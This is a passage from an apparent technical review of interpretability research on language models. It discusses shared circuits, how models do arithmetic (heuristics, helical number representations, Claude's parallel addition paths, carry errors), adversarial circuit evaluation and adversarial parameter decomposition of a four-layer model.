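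The vector for finding the nearest city raised the share of routes built by choosing the nearest city by 56%. The vector for generating routes raised that share by only 5%, but it increased the number of different routes by 144%. Other effects were less specific to one vector. The vector for computing distances made the first distance calculation come 86% earlier, but the vector for generating routes also made it come 76% earlier. These figures are the largest effects across several layers and strengths, so a typical injection would have a smaller effect.

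Some vectors worked outside the task they came from. Lippl and colleagues made one vector from a simple exercise in naming the first point of a path and another from naming the last. When they added either vector while Phi-4 was working on a traveling salesperson problem, the model mentioned the corresponding city more often, with no significant effect on the other city. In Llama-3-8B, they summed a vector for finding the end of a path and one for comparing rewards. With the sum added, the model could find the end point with the higher reward without examples in the prompt nearly as well as it normally did with them. Summing vectors this way worked in some other models but failed in others.

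An injection shows that the later layers respond similarly to the same direction in two tasks. It doesn't show that the model normally produces that direction in both, or which components would produce it. A step in *AlgoTrace* is also a much larger unit than the addition in one layer of Llama, because it is a stretch of written reasoning that may take many forward passes.

### Repair between circuits with little overlap

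Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, tested whether low overlap means that tasks don't share an operation. They used cyclic tasks in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in which the model had to move one or two steps forwards or backwards through a list such as the weekdays, months, alphabet or musical notes. For each of seven tasks, they found a small set of MLP neurons in one layer that was enough to produce most of that layer's contribution to the task.

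The median overlap was 0.122 on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. Two sets of 100 neurons with this score would have about 22 in common.

They then tried to repair one task with another:

1. Choose a target question, such as which day is two days after Wednesday, and a donor task, such as months.
2. Run the target question with the donor task's neurons set to zero, which makes the model less sure of the right answer.
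3. Give those neurons the values they have on a donor question that also moves two steps forwards, from a month at about the same point in its cycle.
4. Repeat step 3 with a donor question that moves by a different number of steps or in the other direction.

The score is the share of the loss that the new values restore:

$$R = \frac{M_p - M_a}{M_f - M_a}$$

$M$ is the margin between the score of the right answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong answer, measured in the full model ($f$), with the neurons set to zero ($a$), and after the repair ($p$). If the margin falls from 4 to 2 and the repair raises it to 3.5, the repair has restored 1.5 of the 2 lost, so $R$ is 0.75. Across 42 pairs of tasks, $R$ was 0.65 higher for donors that made the same move than for donors that made a different one (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.84).

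The same neurons received new values in both cases, so the difference must come from the information the values encode about the move. Desai and Pendharkar take the result as evidence that circuits with few neurons in common can still be compatible when their operations match. But the neurons they switched off and then gave new values belonged to the donor's circuit, not the target's. The repair is informative only if the target task already depended on those neurons, and the analysis left out cases where switching them off made little difference. The two tasks may therefore share more components than an overlap of 0.122 suggests. The search kept only the smallest set that was good enough, so it could easily have left out other neurons that help.

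The experiment is good evidence that the tasks represent a move of two steps in a similar way, but weaker evidence that separate components carry out the same operation. A better test of the second claim would be to disable the target's own neurons and see whether the donor's can replace them.

### One head, different signals

A component can also take part in two circuits for different reasons. Franco and colleagues study this by splitting a head's matrix into channels:

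$$x_d^{\top}\,\Omega\,x_s = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_d \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_s)$$

Each channel $k$ has a strength $\sigma_k$, a direction $u_k$ that it reads at the current position, and a direction $v_k$ that it reads at the other position. Suppose a head has two channels of strength 1. In one prompt, the last word and a name both have the readings (1, 0), so the score is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. In another prompt, both have the readings (0, 1), and the score is again 1. The head attends to the name equally in both prompts, and a circuit diagram would show the same link, although the two scores come from different information.

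In the name task, head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small copies the right name whether it comes first, as in "Mary and John ... John", or second, as in "John and Mary ... John". When the right name comes second, four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and head 9 uses this mark. When the right name comes first, the mark would be wrong, and head 9 relies on more general cues about repetition and sentence structure. The combined signals that head 9 received at the last word pointed in partly opposite directions in the two cases.

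Sorting prompts by their signals gave two clean groups in GPT-2 small, one for each order of the names. In Pythia-160M, the groups followed the wording of the sentence instead. In a multilingual model, the same task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese used many of the same components, but the signals between them were often specific to one language. Franco and colleagues treat the descriptions of the signals, which a language model wrote, as suggestive, but the grouping doesn't depend on them.

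Whether GPT-2 uses one algorithm or two here again depends on the level of detail in the description. "Copy the name that isn't repeated" fits both orders of the names, but "copy the second name of the pair" would give the wrong prediction for one of them.

### Overlap as evidence

The amount of overlap depends heavily on both the components counted and the search method. Li and Subramani found that, under one search method, circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56 across different tasks. When they counted single neurons, the index was close to zero for almost every pair of tasks, but circuits for different examples of the same task also had few neurons in common. Two search methods applied to the same task gave circuits with an overlap of 0.23, so changing the method made more difference than changing the task.

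Researchers disagree about how much arithmetic circuits change when numbers are written in words. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) compares connections in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and concludes that overlap depends on the kind of task, not on whether a sum uses digits or words. de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, compare neurons in 13 models and find that the format matters a lot. The average Jaccard index between the neurons for sums in digits and those for sums in words was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. Each set contained the top 1% of neurons, so random sets would score about 0.005, far below all three values.

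Accuracy followed the same order. The median model solved 87% of the sums in digits, 36% in English, 18% in Spanish and 7% in Italian. Models with more overlap between digits and English also did better in English, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.58 for Spanish and not statistically significant for Italian. The models ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, so a generally better model might have both more overlap and higher accuracy without one causing the other.

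Results within each model partly address this concern. de Varda and colleagues measured how strongly each sum expressed in words activated the neurons used for sums in digits. When activation was very weak, the model's answer was almost always wrong, while stronger activation made a correct answer more likely but not certain. In Llama-3.1-8B, this measure explained about as much of the variation in accuracy as the model's uncertainty about its answer did in English (11% and 12%), but much less in Spanish (5% and 20%). The measure can therefore help flag likely errors without an answer key, though it is not the best available predictor.

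One task's circuit can also work well on a second task while the second task's circuit works poorly on the first, and a single overlap score cannot show this difference. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports two versions of one task whose circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.46. The first version's circuit reproduced only 39% of the model's performance on the second version, compared with 93% for the second version's own circuit. The second version's circuit reproduced 96% of the model's performance on the first version, compared with 108% for the first version's own circuit.

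Even a well-controlled test can show that two tasks share components without showing what those components compute. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) selected eight attention heads in Pythia-410M using only prompts with long strings of the letters B and C, where the number of each letter affected the model's answer. They then removed these heads while the model read ordinary sentences and judged which of two claims had more reports in its favour. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 when they removed random heads from the same layers. The heads matter for both tasks, but they might compare quantities in both or just help the model choose between "yes" and "no".

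High overlap between the circuits for two tasks, compared with unrelated tasks and random sets of parts, shows that the tasks depend on many of the same parts, but not that those parts do the same thing in both. Low overlap shows even less, because different searches can find different circuits for a single mechanism, as Makou and colleagues found with token copying. Llama's addition neurons are a convincing case of reuse mainly because a sum computed in a problem about months still works as a sum when someone moves it into a plain arithmetic problem.

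## Lookup tables, heuristics and mixed procedures

A network can also give correct sums without adding anything. Suppose someone builds one that stores the answers to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, with one hidden unit for each pair. The unit for 36 + 59 is

$$h = \text{ReLU}(x_{36} + z_{59} - 1)$$

where $x_{36}$ is 1 if the first number is 36 and 0 otherwise, and $z_{59}$ is 1 if the second number is 59 and 0 otherwise. Only this pair makes $h$ positive, and the unit's output weight then raises the score of 95. A second network uses column addition. It looks up 6 + 9 = 15 in a table of one-digit sums, writes 5, carries 1 and works out 3 + 5 + 1 = 9.

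Both networks answer all 10,000 questions correctly, but they differ in other ways:

| | Table of all sums | Column addition |
|---|---|---|
| Stored sums | 10,000 | 100, plus a rule for carrying |
| Intermediate states | Which pair of numbers it is | The ones digit, the carry and the tens digit |
| Answer to 136 + 259 | None | 395, if the network can repeat the step for a third column |
| Effect of deleting one stored sum | One wrong answer | 199 wrong answers, if the sum is 6 + 9 |
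| Effect of moving the carry from 31 + 52 into 36 + 59 | There is no carry to move | The answer becomes 85 |

Deleting 6 + 9 breaks 100 questions that use it in the ones column and 100 that use it in the tens column, with 66 + 99 counted in both groups.

Size alone doesn't rule out such a table in a language model. One MLP block in Llama-3-8B has about 14,000 neurons, more than the 10,000 that the table needs. The distinction between a lookup table and column addition is also not completely sharp. Column addition contains a small table too, but it uses each stored sum in many questions and combines the results.

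### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that language models do arithmetic neither with a general algorithm nor from memory. They studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on short addition, subtraction, multiplication and division prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Their main results are for Llama3-8B, which treats every number up to 1,000 as a single token.

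Researchers first used activation patching to find a circuit for arithmetic. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLP blocks in the second half of the model compute the answer. When the researchers replaced activations outside the circuit with their averages, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the right answer. Each operation needed only about 200 neurons in each of the 16 later MLP blocks, or about 3,200 in total, for good performance. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it.

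Many of these neurons respond to a pattern that a person can recognise. One neuron in layer 24, for example, is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180. Others respond when one of the numbers is even or lies in a certain range. Nikankin and colleagues call each such rule a heuristic and the whole collection a "bag of heuristics". No single rule determines the answer, but several together can. In a made-up example for 36 + 59, each of three rules adds 1 to the score of every number that fits it:

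| Candidate | From 88 to 97 | Multiple of 5 | Odd | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 90 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 93 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 85 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Without the rule for odd numbers, 90 and 95 tie. If the rule for size is removed instead, 95 ties with all other odd multiples of 5, including 85 and 105.

An automated method matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons to at least one type of heuristic. It counted a match when the prompts that activated the neuron most overlapped by more than 60% with the prompts that the rule covers. Two ablation experiments then tested whether the model depends on these rules:

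- The researchers removed all neurons of one type. Accuracy on prompts to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, more than on other prompts. It didn't fall to zero, presumably because other rules still supported the answer.
- They took one prompt at a time, worked out which rules should apply to it, and removed the neurons that matched those rules best. This did much more harm than removing equally many neurons whose rules did not apply. In Pythia, removing 25 neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

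The second experiment is the stronger evidence, because the rules predicted which neurons would matter for a particular sum. The number of neurons also counts against a plain table, since 3,200 neurons are far too few to store one addition each when about 500,000 additions have results up to 1,000. But the researchers defined the types of heuristic after looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that this may impose human categories on the model.

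They also compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more neurons applied to the prompts it got wrong, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. The model therefore seems to fail because this support is too weak, not because it lacks heuristics. In Pythia, the heuristics developed gradually from the earliest checkpoint studied, with no sign of the shift from memorising to a general procedure that occurs in small addition networks.

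### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a very different conclusion from GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They used all 10,000 sums from the thought experiment, on which the models scored 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%. They propose that a model represents a number $a$ with nine values:

$$a, \quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

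With one circle, this makes a helix, a curve like a spiral staircase. If $T$ is 10, the numbers 6, 16, 26 and 36 lie directly above one another, and the first value gives their height. To add two numbers, the model would turn the circles as in the clock algorithm for modular addition.

To test the representation, the researchers took a prompt with a different first number and replaced the state at that number with one for the original number. In GPT-J, the real state raised the score of the original answer by up to 8.34, and the nine-value approximation raised it by up to 7.21. A polynomial with nine terms reached only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit any arbitrary data.

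In GPT-J, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last position.
2. MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for $a + b$.
3. MLP blocks in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

The second step is the addition itself, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the method the neurons use. They suspect that the neurons use the trigonometric identities for adding angles. They wrote formulas, based on the helices, for the inputs to the most important neurons. Replacing the real inputs with values from these formulas kept about 75% of the performance. The helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models.

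This 75% and the 96% for the arithmetic circuit measure different things. The 96% shows that the researchers had found the right parts of the model, regardless of what those parts computed. The 75% comes from testing what the neurons respond to, which is a harder test to pass. The heuristics account applies more broadly, to all four operations. For integer division and multiplication by 1.5, a helix captured less of the relevant information than a standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions.

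### Two descriptions of the same neurons

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes research on arithmetic as split between a camp that finds algorithms and one that finds heuristics. Evidence from 2026 suggests that the two camps were partly describing the same neurons. *Arithmetic in the Wild*, which found the shared base-10 addition in Llama, describes one neuron that responds when an even and an odd number add up to an odd sum, and another that responds only when two even numbers add up to an even sum. Each neuron looks like a heuristic on its own, but together they write the sum's position on the circle with period 2, as the other groups of neurons do for longer periods.

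*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) notes that the parts of this circuit determine the answer together, though each is ambiguous alone. The reconciliation holds for addition in one MLP block of one model. It doesn't cover multiplication or division, or show that every range or digit pattern in the bag of heuristics belongs to a larger geometric scheme.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, followed up on the heuristics account in three Llama-3 models. They looked for important neurons in plain sums, word problems and Python code, and found a small set common to all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, they copied the activations of these neurons from the successful run to the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this corrected over 97% of the errors.

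Naganna and colleagues conclude that the errors come from different activations in a shared circuit, which is plausible but not proven by the repair. The neurons are in the later layers at the last position, so their activations in the successful run may already contain the answer. The experiment shows that the rest of the model can use that answer in either format, but not whether the neurons would have calculated it in the failed run if they had received better input.

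### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model used in its chatbot. Their method, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe in *Circuit Tracing*, replaces the MLP blocks with a more interpretable component trained to approximate them. The researchers can then follow how features affect one another on a particular prompt. For 36 + 59, they found two paths that run in parallel:

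| Path | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rough size | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Near 92 |
| Last digit | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | Ends in 5 |

The model combines the results to get 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. Numbers with the same last digit are 10 apart, so the rough path's estimate only has to be less than 5 away from the right answer. If this is how the model adds, a worse estimate should produce an answer that is wrong by 10 but has the right last digit.

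The second path contains a real lookup table, since the model has memorised that adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model also uses this entry outside plain sums. The same feature was active in a list of academic references, where the model had to predict the year of a journal's volume 36. The journal's volumes count from 1959, so the year was 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9.

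The researchers also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in school. The trace instead shows no separate carry, and the model works out the rough size in parallel with the last digit. The description is right that the model combines the 6 and the 9. The researchers think Claude learned to describe addition from explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a separate process that gave it no insight into its own method. The self-description is a single example, and the trace's accuracy depends on how well the replacement component matches the original model.

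### Errors near a carry

A similar division between exact and approximate information appears in a harder task. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it needs each carry before it has written the digits that produce it. Wen and colleagues propose that it estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential:

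$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

Here $r_1$ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, $r_2$ is the sum in the column after that, and so on. Rounding $\Phi$ down gives the carry. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the ones to 11, so $\Phi = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51$ and the carry is 1. The hundreds add up to 5, so the digit is 5 + 1 = 6, which matches the full answer of 651.

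The model's estimate of the carry potential is noisy, which matters little at 1.51 but can cause errors near a whole number. For 100 + 240 + 358, the potential at the hundreds digit is 0.98, so the carry should be 0 and the answer is 698. If the estimate is too high by 0.03, the carry becomes 1 and the model outputs 7 instead of 6. Wen and colleagues found that errors cluster near these thresholds, which explains why so many wrong digits are off by one. They infer the mechanism mostly from what they can decode from the last layer, so the evidence that the model uses the carry potential this way is weaker than the evidence that the potential predicts the errors.

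Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, found that a model can partly compute the right answer even when it gives a wrong one. They trained probes to predict the first digit of the right answer from Gemma 2 2B's activations on three-digit additions, about half of which the model got wrong. The best probes were over 90% accurate, so they must have been right for at least about 80% of the sums the model got wrong. The probes probably weren't doing the addition themselves, since both numbers were readable in layer 5 but the answer became readable only much later. Sun and colleagues think the model contains partial, noisy information about the right answer and sometimes fails to use it.

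### A circuit that leaves out the gift

Most tests of a circuit use averages, which can hide errors on particular inputs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the worst cases instead in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*. They tested the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for choosing a name, along with circuits for two other tasks. They paired 1,000 ordinary sentences with 1,000 others. For each pair, they replaced the activations outside the circuit with those from the second sentence, then measured the KL divergence between the outputs of the circuit and the full model. KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is 0 when they are identical.

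For one sentence, "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", the full model predicted "Tiffany". With activations from a sentence about Samuel, Adam and Daniel, the circuit's top prediction was "them". The divergence was 14.64, compared with an average of 5.15 for the task. The sentence is an ordinary example of the template that the circuit was supposed to explain.

The other sentence in each pair could mention a different place and object, which made the test harsher than the original. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso kept the place and object the same, the average divergence fell to 0.59, but the worst case was still more than 15 standard deviations above that average. The circuit sometimes repeated the giver's name or took a name from the other sentence. A circuit for completing sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later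 year did much better. Its first choice matched the full model's even in the ten worst cases.

Six of the ten worst cases for the name circuit involved a kiss or a necklace, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspected that romantic objects activate other parts of the model. The ten cases alone are weak evidence for this, because the data contained only eight objects, three of them romantic (a ring, a kiss and a necklace), and the same sentence about a kiss appeared four times.

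*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that the object matters. It compares circuits with the full model separately on the model's right and wrong answers. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in only 884 of 100,000 sentences. With everything outside the circuit set to average values, four circuits for this task matched between 97.3% and 99.5% of the model's right answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. The circuit found by Wang and colleagues matched 15.2% of the errors.

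Zhang and colleagues then searched for missing parts of the circuit. They restored the outputs of omitted attention heads at 63 combinations of head and position, and tested the result on 26,000 new sentences. The share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while the share of right answers it reproduced fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. With random additions of the same kind, the circuit reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. Because the model makes so few errors, the larger circuit reproduced only 137 more of them. It also reproduced 106 fewer right answers, so its overall agreement with the model barely improved.

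To find the cause of the 137 errors, the researchers replaced the information that the restored heads took from the object with information from the word "snack". The model then gave the right name in 107 cases. Much of the effect passed through the inhibition heads, which normally steer later heads away from the repeated name. The procedure "drop the name that appears twice" therefore describes the model's successes well, but it leaves out the influence of the word for the gift, which often causes the model's failures.

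The same concern applies to arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues looked for their circuit using prompts that the model answered correctly, so the circuit's 96% score is weak evidence about wrong answers. They also compared prompts the model answered correctly with prompts it answered incorrectly. That comparison is more relevant, but they found only a slight difference in support.

### Whether a bag of heuristics is an algorithm

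A fixed set of rules whose outputs the network adds up is an algorithm in the sense used so far, although Nikankin and colleagues contrast heuristics with algorithms. Each rule's condition can serve as a variable, and the same rules apply to every sum. The account also passes a causal test, since it predicts which neurons one must remove to make a given answer wrong. Memorised parts do not disqualify a procedure, since column addition is an algorithm and relies on 100 memorised sums.

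The objection is that such an account may predict much less about new inputs than column addition does. Knowing that one neuron responds to results between 150 and 180 doesn't tell someone how the model handles results above 1,000, for which it might need other neurons or have none. A list of thousands of rules is also hard to use without running the network, which undermines one of the main reasons for looking for an algorithm.

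A small set of rules with a known way of combining them does better. The two-path account of Claude predicts errors of 10, and the carry-potential account of Qwen predicts which digits are most likely to be wrong. Both accounts include an approximate step, and many of their predictions come from knowing where that step fails.

A mathematical description of a model's method does not guarantee that the model will succeed on new inputs. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* argues that a general addition circuit justifies trust in unseen cases only to the extent that the model keeps using the circuit and the circuit keeps controlling the output. In GPT-J, for example, the part of the helix that tracks size rises almost in a straight line from 0 to 99 but jumps sharply at 100, which Kantamneni and Tegmark take to mean that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. Knowing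 how GPT-J adds two-digit numbers therefore doesn't establish how it adds larger ones. Claude's memorised rule for 6 and 9, by contrast, already works in lists of references.

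## Finding parts of the algorithm in the weights

The trace of 36 + 59 in Claude uses a replacement for the model's MLP blocks, so it doesn't identify the weights that do the addition. Methods that read or swap activations don't identify the weights behind a computation either, because activations are its results. If a direction in the residual stream means "the previous word was Nobel", many matrices in earlier layers may have added to it, and many in later layers may respond to it. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) point out in *Weights Read and Write Features* that finding a feature doesn't directly reveal which weights produce or use it.

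Looking at weights one at a time doesn't help much in finding parts of the algorithm. An article in the online journal Transformer Circuits Thread describes a one-layer transformer that completes the word "acetylcholine". Researchers can split the score of each possible next token into contributions from separate paths through the weights. But it remains unclear which weights improve predictions, in this context or another, and which only add tolerable noise. Neurons and attention heads are larger units, but a neuron may respond to several unrelated properties, and a single task may be spread across several heads.

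Parameter decomposition looks for better units. It treats all of a network's weights as one long vector $\theta$ and writes it as a sum:

$$\theta = \theta_1 + \theta_2 + \dots + \theta_C$$

Each piece has as many entries as $\theta$, though most entries may be 0. The aim is to choose the pieces so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input.

### A matrix in two pieces

Suppose a network contains this small weight matrix, which we split into two pieces, $P$ and $Q$:

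$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Both pieces have rank one, which means that each reads a single direction and writes a single direction. $P$ measures how far the input lies along (1, 1) and outputs that many copies of (2, 2). $Q$ does the same with (1, −1) for both directions. Suppose the rest of the network sends the matrix only three inputs:

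| Input | Output of $P$ | Output of $Q$ | Output of the whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (4, 4) | (0, 0) | (4, 4) |
| (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (2, −2) | (2, −2) |
| (2, 0) | (4, 4) | (2, −2) | (6, 2) |

The network needs only $P$ for the first input and only $Q$ for the second. The four individual weights don't divide between the inputs in this way. For example, deleting the 3 in the top left corner changes both outputs, the first to (1, 4) and the second to (−1, −2).

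A decomposition can use few pieces per input and still misdescribe the algorithm. Let $R$ be a matrix with 3 and 1 in its first column and zeros in its second, and add both $R$ and $-R$ to the list. The four pieces still sum to the original matrix. $R$ turns (2, 0) into (6, 2), so we can now get the correct output for each of the three inputs by keeping just one piece: $P$, $Q$ or $R$. But $R$ only stores the answer for (2, 0), as we can see by removing some of the other pieces but not all. If we keep $P$ along with $R$, the output becomes (10, 6). In the original decomposition into $P$ and $Q$, by contrast, we can remove all of $Q$, half of it or none of it on (1, 1), and the output stays the same.

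### Adversarial parameter decomposition

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, apply this idea to a whole language model. Half of the eight authors work at Goodfire, an interpretability company. They call their method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, and it has four requirements:

| Requirement | How training enforces it |
|---|---|
| The pieces sum to the original weights | A remainder holds whatever the pieces miss, and a penalty keeps it small |
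| The network needs few pieces on each input | A penalty on the predicted importance of each piece |
| One can remove the other pieces in any combination | The output must survive both random and deliberately harmful removals |
| Each piece is simple | Every piece has rank one, and frequent use costs extra |

The procedure goes as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as $W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta$, where $v_c$ is the direction that piece $c$ reads, $u_c$ is the direction it writes and $\Delta$ is the remainder. There may be more pieces than rows or columns, which allows the method to separate computations on features in superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues call these pieces subcomponents.
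2. Train a second network to predict the importance $g_c$ of each piece at each token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary).
3. Multiply each piece by $m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$, where $r_c$ is between 0 and 1. A necessary piece always keeps its full strength, while a removable one can have any strength from 0 to 1. The remainder always counts as removable.
4. Choose the values of $r_c$ at random in one run. In another, search for the values that change the model's output most.
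5. Adjust the pieces and the second network so that the output stays close to the original while the importances fall. Then repeat from step 2.

The search in step 4 makes the method adversarial. Random removals aren't enough. Suppose 100 pieces count as removable, and half add 0.1 to a token's score while the other half subtract 0.1, so together they have no effect. Setting their strengths at random typically shifts the score by about 0.3, but removing only the pieces that subtract raises it by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues found that after training with random removals alone, a search could find removals that made the output worse than random.

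The example also shows how the test can be too strict. Where features overlap, unused pieces always add a little noise, and a search that tailors its removals to one text can make all this noise add up in one direction. When evaluating a decomposition, the researchers therefore make the search use the same removals for every text in a batch, so that it is more likely to find systematic faults.

Training adds an extra penalty for frequent use because one rank-one piece can do two unrelated jobs. In some decompositions, a piece seemed to do one job when the input pointed along its reading direction and another when it pointed the opposite way. If the network needs a piece on $s$ tokens, the extra penalty is proportional to $s \log_2(1 + s)$. One piece that does two jobs on a total of eight tokens gives 8 × 3.17 = 25.4, while two pieces with four tokens each give 2 × 4 × 2.32 = 18.6, so training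 favours using a separate piece for each job.

VPD builds on two earlier methods from 2025. In attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), each piece was as large as the whole network, and researchers had to choose in advance how many pieces each input should use. Lee Sharkey, one of APD's inventors, explained in episode 41 of the podcast AXRP (2025) that the pieces also have to be simple, because otherwise a single piece containing the entire network would be a valid answer. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced the rank-one pieces, the predicted importances and the random removals, and recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks. VPD added the adversarial search and the penalty for frequent use.

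### Decomposing a four-layer model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a language model with four layers and 67 million weights, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings. They allowed up to 38,912 pieces for the model's 24 matrices, but training used only about 10,000. On average, the model needed 205 of these pieces at each token.

They tested the pieces by measuring how well the model still predicted text. The loss in the table is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. The last column gives the share of the original training computation the model had used when it reached the same loss.

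| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Necessary pieces, plus the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Necessary pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

The increase from 2.71 to 2.94 undoes most of the training. In the adversarial test, which is harder, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful removals and 25 after 160 steps. The decomposition therefore only partly satisfies the third requirement, as Shi and colleagues also note. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness because of the noise problem, but they think a much more robust decomposition is possible.

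They compared their pieces with transcoders, which are wide, sparsely active networks trained to imitate MLP blocks. (The replacement in Claude was a transcoder whose features can write to several layers.) When they replaced all four MLP blocks at once, VPD increased the loss less than transcoders with the same number of active parts, under all three ways of counting parts.

But the comparison was uneven, because training fitted VPD to the model's final output and the transcoders to the output of each layer. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD no longer had a clear lead. One transcoder that always received the original model's activations raised the loss by only 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD. However, such transcoders raised the loss by about 3 when their inputs included errors from transcoders in earlier layers. VPD raised it by between 0.32 and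 0.42 in every arrangement. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had partly learned to compensate for particular errors instead of imitating each block.

They also varied the number of pieces available from half to four times the original. VPD always used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces, counted slightly differently from before. The number of active transcoder features grew roughly in line with the number available, and many of the new features were narrower versions of old ones. This is good evidence that the requirement about combinations prevents the kind of memorised piece that $R$ represents.

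### Attention shared between heads

An attention head scores each position with two matrices, the query matrix for the current position and the key matrix for the position it might read. If both matrices are sums of pieces, the score is a sum over pairs of pieces:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{c,c'} (x_d \cdot v_c)\,(u_c \cdot u_{c'})\,(v_{c'} \cdot x_s)$$

Here $c$ is a query piece, $c'$ is a key piece, and $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the states at the two positions. The formula leaves out a rotation that depends on the distance between the positions. A piece can cover all the heads in a layer, so the same pair of pieces can contribute to the scores of several heads.

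In the model's second layer, one pair of pieces makes tokens attend to the recent past. Both pieces are necessary on more than 96% of tokens, and they have substantial weight in several of the layer's six heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally attended to them strongly, while removing any other query piece had almost no effect. Studying only the head that attends most strongly to the previous token would therefore have revealed only part of the mechanism.

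The same query piece also works with a second key piece, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks and is necessary on about 16% of tokens. Together they direct attention to the last boundary in the text, at different distances in different heads. This would help the model close brackets or continue a list, though the researchers didn't trace how later layers use the information.

A third example shows why a piece's activation and its importance can differ. One query piece is strongly active on most verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it is important mainly after "it", "there" or "here", as in "there is", because it has little effect unless a matching key piece is active earlier in the text. There are two matching key pieces, one for "it" and one mainly for "there". The detector is crude and sometimes makes a verb attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

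### Predicting a pronoun and a bracket

To follow whole computations, Bushnaq and colleagues estimated how strongly each piece directly affects others on a given prompt. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The two strongest contributions come from separate paths:

- An MLP block in the first layer responds to "princess", and attention in the last layer carries the information that she is female to the position of "lost". Removing one output piece of that attention layer changes the model's top prediction to "his".
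- An MLP block in the third layer responds to the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely.

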